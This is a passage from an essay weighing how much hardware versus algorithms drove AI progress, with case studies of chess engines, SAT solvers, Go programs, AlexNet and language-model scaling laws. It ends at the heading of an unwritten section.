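The opposite swap, running old software on new hardware, has been harder to carry out. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so faster hardware had not closed the gap, but the result was too one-sided to measure how large the gap was.

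Beating Kasparov is easier than beating Stockfish. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2,415 on a 90-MHz Pentium. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the processor's speed adds about 60 points. At that rate, Rebel would reach Kasparov's level on a computer about 150 times faster, and desktop computers have improved by much more than that. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the PC software of the 1990s needed only faster chips to play at world-champion level.

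Hippke got a cleaner result from two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while the best desktop processor under $1,000 had become eight times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so hardware contributed about three-eighths of the progress. Hippke estimated 30 to 50%. The top of that range is too high, because it comes from dividing the rating points gained from hardware by the gap between the two versions on equal hardware, and that gap is all software. The games were also very short, at thirty seconds or less. The 2021 version contains a small neural network, so some of the software gain depended on compute for training.

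Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at a longer period. Chess programs had improved by about fifty rating points a year for four decades, and she thought the evidence was consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of this, though she called the estimates "very noisy". A later version of the best program of 2006 was about 200 points stronger on the same hardware. When a Swedish rating list moved its programs to much faster computers in 2008, their ratings rose by an average of 120 points. Two historians of computer chess had earlier found that deeper search on faster machines could account for all the progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace pointed out that this would mean better programming had contributed almost nothing in those eleven years, which is hard to believe.

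### Why the shares don't add up

Dividing the credit into percentages assumes that hardware and software make separate contributions. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, the experiment with logic-puzzle programs, is a good test of this assumption because it filled all four cells of the swap comparison. Each program had fifteen minutes to solve each of 200 problems. These are the average numbers that *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* reports, rounded to the nearest whole problem:

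| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvers from 1996 to 2003** | 53 | 80 |
| **Solvers from 2016 to 2019** | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. About half of the improvement appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer. This depends partly on which problems were in the test, since a program gets no credit for nearly solving one. With a different selection, the sum of the two separate gains might have been closer to the combined gain.

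The results for individual solvers suggest the interaction is real, though. MapleSat19, which won the field's main competition in 2019, solved more problems than any other solver on the new computer but fewer than the other two modern solvers on the old one. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress barely helped it. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Old methods differ greatly in how much they benefit from faster machines, and new methods often suit the machines they were developed on.

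Christiano made the same point about chess. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. To measure the third, he proposed finding how many times less compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on old hardware, and how many times more compute an old program needs to beat a new one running on new hardware. If the second ratio is much larger than the first, programmers have partly been adapting their software to faster machines. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. Hippke's tests cover parts of it, but they use different programs and periods for the two comparisons.

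### Compute and ideas that rise together

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave hardware much more credit. They fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of the programs' computing power. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. That share was 49% for Go, 73 to 94% for weather forecasts, 85% for oil exploration by BP, and 87% for protein structure prediction, where they had data on only five systems.

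Hardware may have caused less than 88% of the progress. Suppose that every seven years chess programmers get computers that are ten times faster, which adds 120 points, and also have new ideas that add another 120. A line fitted to the data will rise 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and it will fit almost perfectly, even though hardware caused only half of the gain. The actual chess data look much like this. Compute grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, or about 270 in seven years. The slope would be about the same whatever mix of hardware and ideas produced the improvement.

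In the paper's supplement, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in compute with changes in ratings, rather than their levels, which removes most of the shared upward trend. Compute then accounted for only 3% of the variation in chess and 24% in Go. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute fell to 93 points in chess but held up fairly well in Go, at 209. They note that this is a demanding test, since programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. Differences between individual programs are also noisy. Compute may therefore still matter in chess despite the 3%, but the 88% comes mainly from compute and ratings both rising over time.

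Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments in which engineers varied the compute and observed the effect, which is a better argument than the regression. When Deep Blue's team planned their machine, they estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points. Over the whole period compute increased a hundred-million-fold, or eight factors of ten, which at that rate would add 1,600 points. Programs gained about 2,300 points in all, so hardware would account for roughly two-thirds of the gain. This estimate can't be exact, because extra speed helps slow machines more than fast ones, but it is more meaningful than the 88% figure.

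The paper's conclusion also makes a concession by attributing half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it." Counting these together is reasonable for an economist who wants to know what would happen if chips stopped improving, but not for assessing the hardware-bottleneck thesis, because Moravec and his critics disagreed about whether those algorithm changes would come easily.

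### Go before neural networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In the year Deep Blue won, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that Go was hard for computers because the number of possible games is enormous and positions are difficult to evaluate. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible sequences in chess and about 130,000 in Go. At 200 million positions a second, an exhaustive search of every sequence of four opening moves in Go would take about 84 seconds, and five moves would take more than eight hours. Evaluation was at least as big a problem. A chess program can learn a good deal about a position by counting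 pieces, but all stones in Go are alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive, which may remain unclear for dozens of moves.

In 2006, programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no evaluation function. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each side wins. It tries promising moves more often, so it gradually searches the best lines of play most deeply. Programs using this method reached advanced amateur level on a small 9-by-9 board.

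Monte Carlo tree search also gave Go programmers a good use for faster computers. Grace reports that doubling the number of these quick games, or playouts, added about 100 Elo points, though the benefit shrank as the number grew. In 2008 MoGo's makers ran it on supercomputers. But the quality of the program still mattered, since MoGo played as well with 64 playouts as a weaker program, FatMan, did with 1,024.

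Grace thought in 2013 that hardware had contributed around half of the progress in Go, as in chess. This was a reasonable reading of the previous thirty years, in which programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year, but it did not anticipate the progress that deep learning would soon bring.

### AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined Monte Carlo tree search with deep neural networks to make AlphaGo. A policy network suggested good moves, so the search could skip most of the others. A value network learned to estimate who was winning, which solved the old evaluation problem. AlphaGo learned from human games and games against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016.

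Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They multiplied a rough count of processors by the improvement in chips since 1997, so the figure is only a guide to the scale.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely from self-play, without human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. To play, it used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the earlier version had used 48.

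Self-play turned compute into training data. A program that knows the rules of Go can generate as many games as its hardware can run, and the rules determine who won each one. Additional hardware could therefore help more here than in most of AI, where somebody has to collect the data.

DeepMind then extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) says that the best chess programs until then had used evaluation functions refined by human experts over several decades, whereas AlphaZero learned its own.

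AlphaZero's main training run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 years of work for one TPU. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, took about 74 years of work for one V100 graphics processor. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then trained a stronger program, KataGo, with 1.4 V100-years of computation, about a fiftieth of what ELF used. The training took 19 days on fewer than thirty processors (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

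Wu measured where some of the saving came from by leaving out one improvement at a time in runs of about two days. Each factor is the extra training that KataGo needed without it:

| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Extra inputs and rules specific to Go | 1.55 |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 |
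| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Exploring unusual moves without learning to imitate the bad ones | 1.25 |

The top entry shows how a method can replace compute. AlphaZero learns from a lost game only that it lost, so it needs many more games to identify the mistake. KataGo also learns which parts of the board each player ended up with, so it can locate the mistake. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and briefly on the rest, which helps because the value network needs many finished games, while the policy network needs carefully searched moves.

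The six factors multiply to about 9. Wu thought this too low because several of the improvements became more useful as training went on, and attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering. Scores, territory and the Go-specific inputs contribute a factor of about 2.6, so part of the saving came from putting knowledge of Go back into the program, and that part may not transfer to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching positions more carefully may differ between Go and chess.

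### What each game needed

Chess supports the sufficient reading quite well. Deep Blue was close to an old method on a new machine. It scaled up Deep Thought, which students at Carnegie Mellon had built ten years earlier, and its chips followed the design of a 1970s chess machine. Its success took a little more than better hardware, since grandmasters had helped to tune its scoring, and Kasparov beat it in 1996 before losing to an improved version the next year. But nobody had to discover a new way of playing, because Moravec's "known brute force solutions" did exist for chess.

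The necessary reading fails for hardware on Deep Blue's scale, since Stockfish could have done the same job on a desktop computer. On the binding reading, compute was probably the better investment up to 1997, while each tenfold increase in speed reliably added around 200 rating points. Its advantage looks less clear after that, and software contributed more between 2013 and 2021.

Go contradicts the claim that faster hardware is sufficient for strong play. Before 2006, nobody had a method that could turn a much faster computer into a strong player, and Monte Carlo tree search without neural networks gave diminishing returns as computing power increased. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that KataGo plays like a strong amateur on a single processor core with one playout per move, a level that older programs can't reach even on large clusters. The commenter still credited hardware,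 arguing that tree search was old and that faster machines had made neural networks practical.

One can check that against the machines of earlier decades. A V100 performs at most about 15 trillion ordinary floating-point operations a second, or 125 trillion at the lower precision that neural networks can tolerate. At those speeds, KataGo's training would have taken between 20 and 175 years on one of the best supercomputers of 1998, which performed about a trillion operations a second, and between one and eight months on Blue Gene/L in 2005. These rough figures assume both machines ran at full speed, but self-play is easy to divide among many processors because each game is separate.

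The claim that sufficient hardware is necessary therefore holds for learning Go in this way in 1998. By 2005, ten years before AlphaGo beat a professional, the hardware existed, but the method did not, and nobody had a reason to devote a supercomputer to Go for months. With ELF's less efficient training, the same machine would have needed at least four years, which few laboratories would have approved. OpenAI similarly argues that by the time a new capability first appears, better algorithms may already have reduced the computation it requires from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one.

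Cheaper compute probably did help people find the method. Wu could test his improvements in two-day runs on a few dozen processors, whereas a researcher in 2005 would have needed a large share of the world's fastest computer for each attempt. This supports Moravec's weaker claim that faster machines help people discover the software they lack. The lack of a good method was what limited Go programs until 2006, and after that neither more compute nor better methods would have achieved much alone.

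## Image recognition

Image recognition is the case people cite most often in favor of the hardware-bottleneck thesis. In Go, a big enough computer existed about ten years before the right method did, but in image recognition the method seems to have come first. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed the field in 2012, learned by a procedure from the 1980s, and its basic design came from a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described how in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a prologue added in 2017, they credited data as well as hardware, writing, "With enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming".

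### Backpropagation and convolution

Backpropagation is a way of calculating how to adjust each connection strength, or weight, in a neural network. The network produces an answer to a training example, and the program measures the error. The program then calculates how the error would change if each weight in the last layer changed slightly, uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and continues back to the first layer. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer. In a network with 10,000 weights, testing each weight separately would take 10,000 extra runs per adjustment.

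In networks with many layers, the method can suffer from what researchers call the vanishing gradient problem. At each step backwards, the program multiplies the error signal by that layer's weights and by the slope of its neurons' response. If each layer cuts the signal to a quarter, only 1/65,536 of it remains after eight layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn.

Several people invented backpropagation independently. In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton traced it from the control theorists Bryson and Ho in the late 1960s to a 1974 thesis by Paul Werbos. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented it in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well.

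Convolution is a way of arranging a network to suit images. In an ordinary, fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. This amounts to sliding a small filter across the whole image, so a filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner will detect it anywhere. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, or 34,848 weights in total. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 44 billion.

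This is built-in structure, because the designer assumes that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the image. The idea came from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in particular small parts of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 stacked layers of similar detectors and could recognize handwritten characters.

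### The 1989 network and its rerun

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read digits from handwritten zip codes. They used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The network had 9,760 weights. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun workstation, after which the network misread 5% of the test digits. According to the website A History of AI, it misread only 1% when it could reject the most doubtful 9%, and postal services and banks went on to use such systems to sort mail and read checks. The hardware of 1989 was therefore good enough for a useful product if the task was small.

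In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt this network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original digits seem to have disappeared, so he used shrunken images from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. He then added methods invented since 1989, one after another, and separately tried a larger training set.

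| Version of the 1989 network | Test mistakes |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With a newer measure of error | 87 |
| And a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to a pixel, with 60 passes | 43 |
| And dropout and ReLU, with 80 passes | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training images and 100 passes | 54 |
| All the newer methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

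Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Older neurons used an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and so weakens the error signal.

This is a swap comparison with data as a third factor, and it counts against the hardware-bottleneck thesis. The newer methods removed about 60% of the errors using the old data and a network of the old size, and the training would have taken less than twelve days on the Sun. Karpathy found that using more computing only to train the original network for longer made no substantial difference. The larger training set helped, but showing the network 50,000 images a hundred times takes about thirty times as much computing as the original training and would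 have taken three months on the Sun.

The small differences in the table mean little, because a few digits either way could be luck. Karpathy also followed the test score as he chose his changes, which probably makes the newer methods look slightly better than they are. More importantly, he kept the network small. He thought that further progress would need a bigger one, and that some important inventions of the past thirty years only help in far larger networks. Even ReLU gave no substantial gain when he added it alone to the original network. Somebody who had tried it in 1989 would have had little reason to keep it, though it later proved essential to AlexNet. This scale-dependent gain supports Moravec's claim that faster machines help people find better methods.

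### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) did the reverse in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, running an old method on a new machine. By then researchers were using increasingly elaborate systems to read MNIST digits. Many of them believed that backpropagation could not train a network with many layers unless the layers shared weights, as in convolution, or were first trained separately without labels. Cireşan and his colleagues asked whether ordinary deep networks failed altogether or just needed more training.

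They built five fully connected networks with two to nine hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and between 1.3 and 12.1 million weights. They trained them by plain backpropagation on a graphics card, a processor for video games that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. The card ran the training calculations forty times faster than an ordinary processor. Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all of them, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

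The best network had hidden layers of 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 neurons. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%, after 114.5 hours of training. Without the graphics card, the same training would have taken over six months. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from convolutional networks, and an earlier plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 neurons had an error rate of 0.70%. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 0.31% from several plain networks working together.

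Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". The record is weak evidence for this, because the difference between 35 mistakes and 39 could easily be chance. The better evidence is that a plain network matched the elaborate ones. For this task, the sufficient reading is nearly right. The only important newer ingredient was warping the images, which Patrice Simard and his colleagues had introduced in 2003 to imitate the involuntary movements of hand muscles. Warping uses computation to produce training data for handwriting, roughly as self-play does for Go. It works much less well for photographs, because bending a picture of a leopard doesn't produce a picture of a different leopard.

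The result also shows that the type of hardware and the software for programming it mattered, as well as the amount of computing power. Spreading the training over a cluster of computers was hard because the machines spent too long exchanging results, and ordinary processors were too slow. Graphics cards suited the job, but until 2007 programmers had to write any other calculation as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) names both hardware and software tools as major influences on neural network research.

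### ImageNet

Before about 2009, most collections of labeled photographs held tens of thousands of images. That is enough for simple tasks, but objects in ordinary photographs vary so much in position, lighting and surroundings that a network needs far more examples. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted pictures of most things named in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Her team collected images from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

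ImageNet's first release, in 2009, had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the collection grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. The images had to come from the web because no laboratory could have photographed so many kinds of object. Checking them required a crowd of workers, since one person labeling an image every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would have needed about fourteen years to get through 15 million.

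From 2010 the team ran an annual contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error rate was the share of images for which none of the five was correct. The top-1 error rate is based on a single guess.

ImageNet was also a product of cheap hardware, since it depended on digital cameras, disks and a web full of people's photographs. But this is a different claim from Moravec's. His charts showed the power of the machines that AI researchers could use, and a faster computer in Li's laboratory would not have put those photographs on the web.

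### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons. It takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the neurons on each and connected the halves only in certain layers. Training took five to six days, with 90 passes through the images.

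AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on averaging. The runner-up also averaged several programs, which used hand-designed image features. They had the same contest images to learn from, so the contest data alone can't explain the difference.

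Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of several design choices by removing them. The percentages below refer to the top-1 error rate. Their network's rate was 37.5% on the 2010 version of the contest, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method.

| Ingredient | Effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | A small test network learned six times faster |
| A larger network spread over two cards | 1.7 points fewer errors |
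| Scaling each neuron's output by its neighbors' | 1.4 points fewer errors |
| Random changes to color and brightness | More than 1 point fewer errors |
| Overlapping regions when summarizing a layer's output | 0.4 points fewer errors |
| Shifted and mirrored copies of the images | 2,048 times as many training images, though very similar ones |
| Dropout | Much less memorizing of the training images, for twice as many training steps |
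| Each middle convolutional layer | About 2 points fewer errors |

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no percentages for the most important ingredients. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of neuron. If the sixfold difference in training speed held for AlexNet, training it with the older neurons would have taken about a month. Without the shifted and mirrored images, they would have had to use a much smaller network, because a network with 60 million weights can memorize its training images instead of learning what a leopard looks like. Dropout also reduced this problem. The methods of 1989 would therefore probably have done much worse on the same cards and data, although nobody seems to have tested this by entering such a network in the contest.

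Krizhevsky and colleagues still expected most of the next improvements to come from scale. Their experiments suggested that they could get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets to become available". By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three, which they credit to more layers and "a host of technical advances" as well as better hardware.

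Convolutional networks using graphics cards had won contests before AlexNet. Cireşan's group won four image competitions with them between May 2011 and September 2012. AlexNet changed more minds because ImageNet was much harder than the earlier tests.

### AlexNet on a supercomputer of 1997

AlexNet's published design makes it possible to estimate how long an older computer would have needed to train the network. Given the sizes of its layers, classifying one image takes about 724 million multiplications, each followed by an addition.

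| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Classifying one image | 1.45 billion FLOP |
| The same, plus the backward calculation | 4.35 billion FLOP |
| Images shown during training (1.2 million × 90) | 108 million |
| Total | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP |

In a paper submitted in December 1997, Moravec put the speed of the largest supercomputers at a trillion calculations a second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 5.4 days, almost exactly as long as it took in 2012 on two graphics cards made for video games. The two cards were therefore about as fast as one of the world's fastest computers fifteen years earlier.

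Training in 1997 would have taken longer than 5.4 days. A supercomputer of that period reached its top speed only on calculations that suited it. AlexNet adjusts its weights after every 128 images, so to finish in 5.4 days, the machine's thousands of separate processors would have had to share changes to 60 million weights about twice a second. Training would have taken 54 days at a tenth of the top speed and a year and a half at a hundredth. Numerical precision is less of a problem. Supercomputer ratings usually refer to calculations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AlexNet used 32-bit numbers, which take half the memory and can be processed at least as fast. Moravec put the memory of the largest machines at up to a trillion bytes, and the training images would have filled about a quarter of that.

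Hardware that could train AlexNet therefore existed in 1997, but AI researchers couldn't afford it. If such a machine cost $30 million, in line with Moravec's figures, and lasted five years, the 54 days needed for one run would have cost almost $900,000. A physics laboratory might have spent that on one important simulation, but designing AlexNet took many runs. Just testing the effect of removing the five convolutional layers one at a time would have occupied the machine for nine months. A single run would have taken about fifty years on a 300 MIPS workstation, counting each instruction as one FLOP.

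This fits Moravec's prediction about affordability, but even a rich laboratory with a supercomputer in 1997 would have had nothing to train on, because ImageNet did not appear until 2009. Krizhevsky and colleagues called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient", even though their own work relied on graphics cards.

### Why backpropagation had disappointed people

By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. Many of them preferred support vector machines, which take a fixed set of features and learn only how to weight them. These needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. In 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody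 would be using them. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says that both men were wrong, because the obstacle was practical and not theoretical. He gives four reasons for the disappointment:

| Hinton's reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| Computers were thousands of times too slow | Compute |
| The deep networks were too small | Mostly compute |
| Labeled datasets were hundreds of times too small | Data |
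| The initial weights were usually too small, so the error signal died out | Method |

Gao's *A brief history of deep learning* attributes a slightly different list to Hinton, in which the computers were millions of times too slow and the datasets thousands of times too small. This list includes the wrong type of neuron instead of small networks, so two of its four reasons concern methods.

The 1989 network took about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP to train, and AlexNet took roughly seven million times as much. AlexNet also learned from about 165 times as many labeled images, though each was much larger and in color. These ratios fit the figures of "millions" for compute and "hundreds" for data. But the networks performed different tasks, and neither ratio is the smallest increase that would have worked.

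In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, available on VoiceTube, Hinton recalls that he and his colleagues originally thought they lacked the right algorithms. For a long time he believed that learning from labels was itself the mistake. "It turned out it was mainly a question of scale," he says. He has a stake in this explanation, since it implies that he had backed the right method all along, but his own work gives it some support. In 2006 he and two colleagues overcame the problem of initial weights by training each layer separately without labels. Many people saw this as the breakthrough that made deep networks possible, but Cireşan's plain networks and AlexNet both did without it.

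The reasons that concern method still matter because they were easy to address. Larger initial weights and a simpler neuron require no additional hardware. Researchers could have tried both in 1989, but they took about twenty years to settle on them. This is probably because the benefits appear mainly in deep networks with plenty of data, which few researchers had the computing power to train. If so, the shortage of compute delayed the methods as well as the results.

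### The cost of matching AlexNet since 2012

Better methods soon greatly reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to train to that accuracy than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, the usual rate of improvement in chips would have made a given amount of compute 11 times cheaper.

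Together, these two changes cut the cost of training a network as good as AlexNet by a factor of about 480, or roughly nine halvings, and better methods account for about five and a half of those. The estimate depends on the starting point. AlexNet's designers trained it for 90 passes, and if they had stopped at 62, the measured gain from methods would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The comparison also holds performance fixed at the 2012 level, so it measures how quickly an old result got cheaper. It is much weaker evidence of how people reached the better results of later years, when they were also spending more on compute.

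The 44-fold gain and the 1997 example together give a rough test of the necessary reading. With the methods of 2019, the supercomputer would have needed about three hours at full speed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The 300-MIPS workstation would have needed a little over a year instead of fifty years, assuming it had the ImageNet pictures and enough storage for them. A researcher could have waited that long for a single run but, as in chess and Go, not for the experiments that led to those methods.

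## Language models: what more computing achieved

Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The 1997 supercomputer that could have trained AlexNet in 5.4 days at full speed would have needed about ten thousand years to train GPT-3. Language models give the best evidence of what extra compute achieves, because researchers have trained hundreds of them at different sizes by nearly the same method and scored them on the same scale.

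### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it as Li's workers labeled the images for ImageNet. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

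Researchers measure the model's error, or loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token and averaging over the test text. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on that token. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

A language model's loss measures partial progress, unlike a count of solved problems or won games. It falls when the probability of the right token rises from 10% to 11%, even if the model would still guess wrong. The loss is an average over so many tokens that small improvements stand out from luck, so researchers can measure the benefit of a larger model long before the model can do anything useful.

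### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for such formulas at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of each dataset, using about fifty years of graphics-processor time. In all four fields, the error followed a power law in the number of training examples, *m*:

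error = α × m^β

The exponent β was between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, four times as much data halves the error. The German-to-English translator had an exponent of about −0.128, so halving its error would take about 225 times as much data. With an exponent of −0.07, it would take 20,000 times as much.

Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent of the power law. If that holds generally, a better design lowers the error as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor would, at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that it doesn't hold for every change of design. Hestness and colleagues also found that networks with very little data did hardly better than guessing and began to follow the power law only once they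 had more, so a researcher with a small dataset could have tried a good method and seen no sign that it was good.

The translator was an LSTM, so steady improvement with scale did not begin with the transformer, which is a point in Moravec's favor. Hestness and colleagues also made a practical case for scale that is close to the binding reading. They wrote that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", while a company has more control over how much data it collects and computing it buys.

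Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, mostly at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, and they trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted one formula for each input, to apply when the others are plentiful:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

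loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. D is the number of training tokens. C is compute, in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the amount a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day. Doubling the weights reduces the loss by 5%. A tenfold increase in compute reduces it by 11%, and halving the loss takes a million-fold increase. These returns are poor, but they were steady over eight orders of magnitude.

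Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind and combined model size and data in one formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that no model could remove, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and the finite amount of training text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D FLOP, since each token takes two FLOP per weight to process and four more for the backward calculation.

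The formula can be applied to Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, and to Chinchilla, a smaller model that DeepMind planned to train with the same compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

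The formula therefore predicted that Chinchilla would perform slightly better than Gopher, despite being a quarter of the size, and it did. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. The formula had been fitted to models with no more than about 16 billion weights, so this was a real test of its predictions, though only one.

The formula also shows where compute stops helping. With Gopher's 300 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out that the published exponents are rounded. With its more exact values, the infinite model's loss is about 0.01 lower than Chinchilla's, still a very small gain from infinite compute. Model size and training text can partly replace each other, but a shortage of either sets a minimum loss that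 more of the other can't reduce, so language models fit neither the minimum function nor the Cobb-Douglas function exactly.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the second recommendation at about 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Engineers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model with long training is cheaper to run.

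### How little the design mattered

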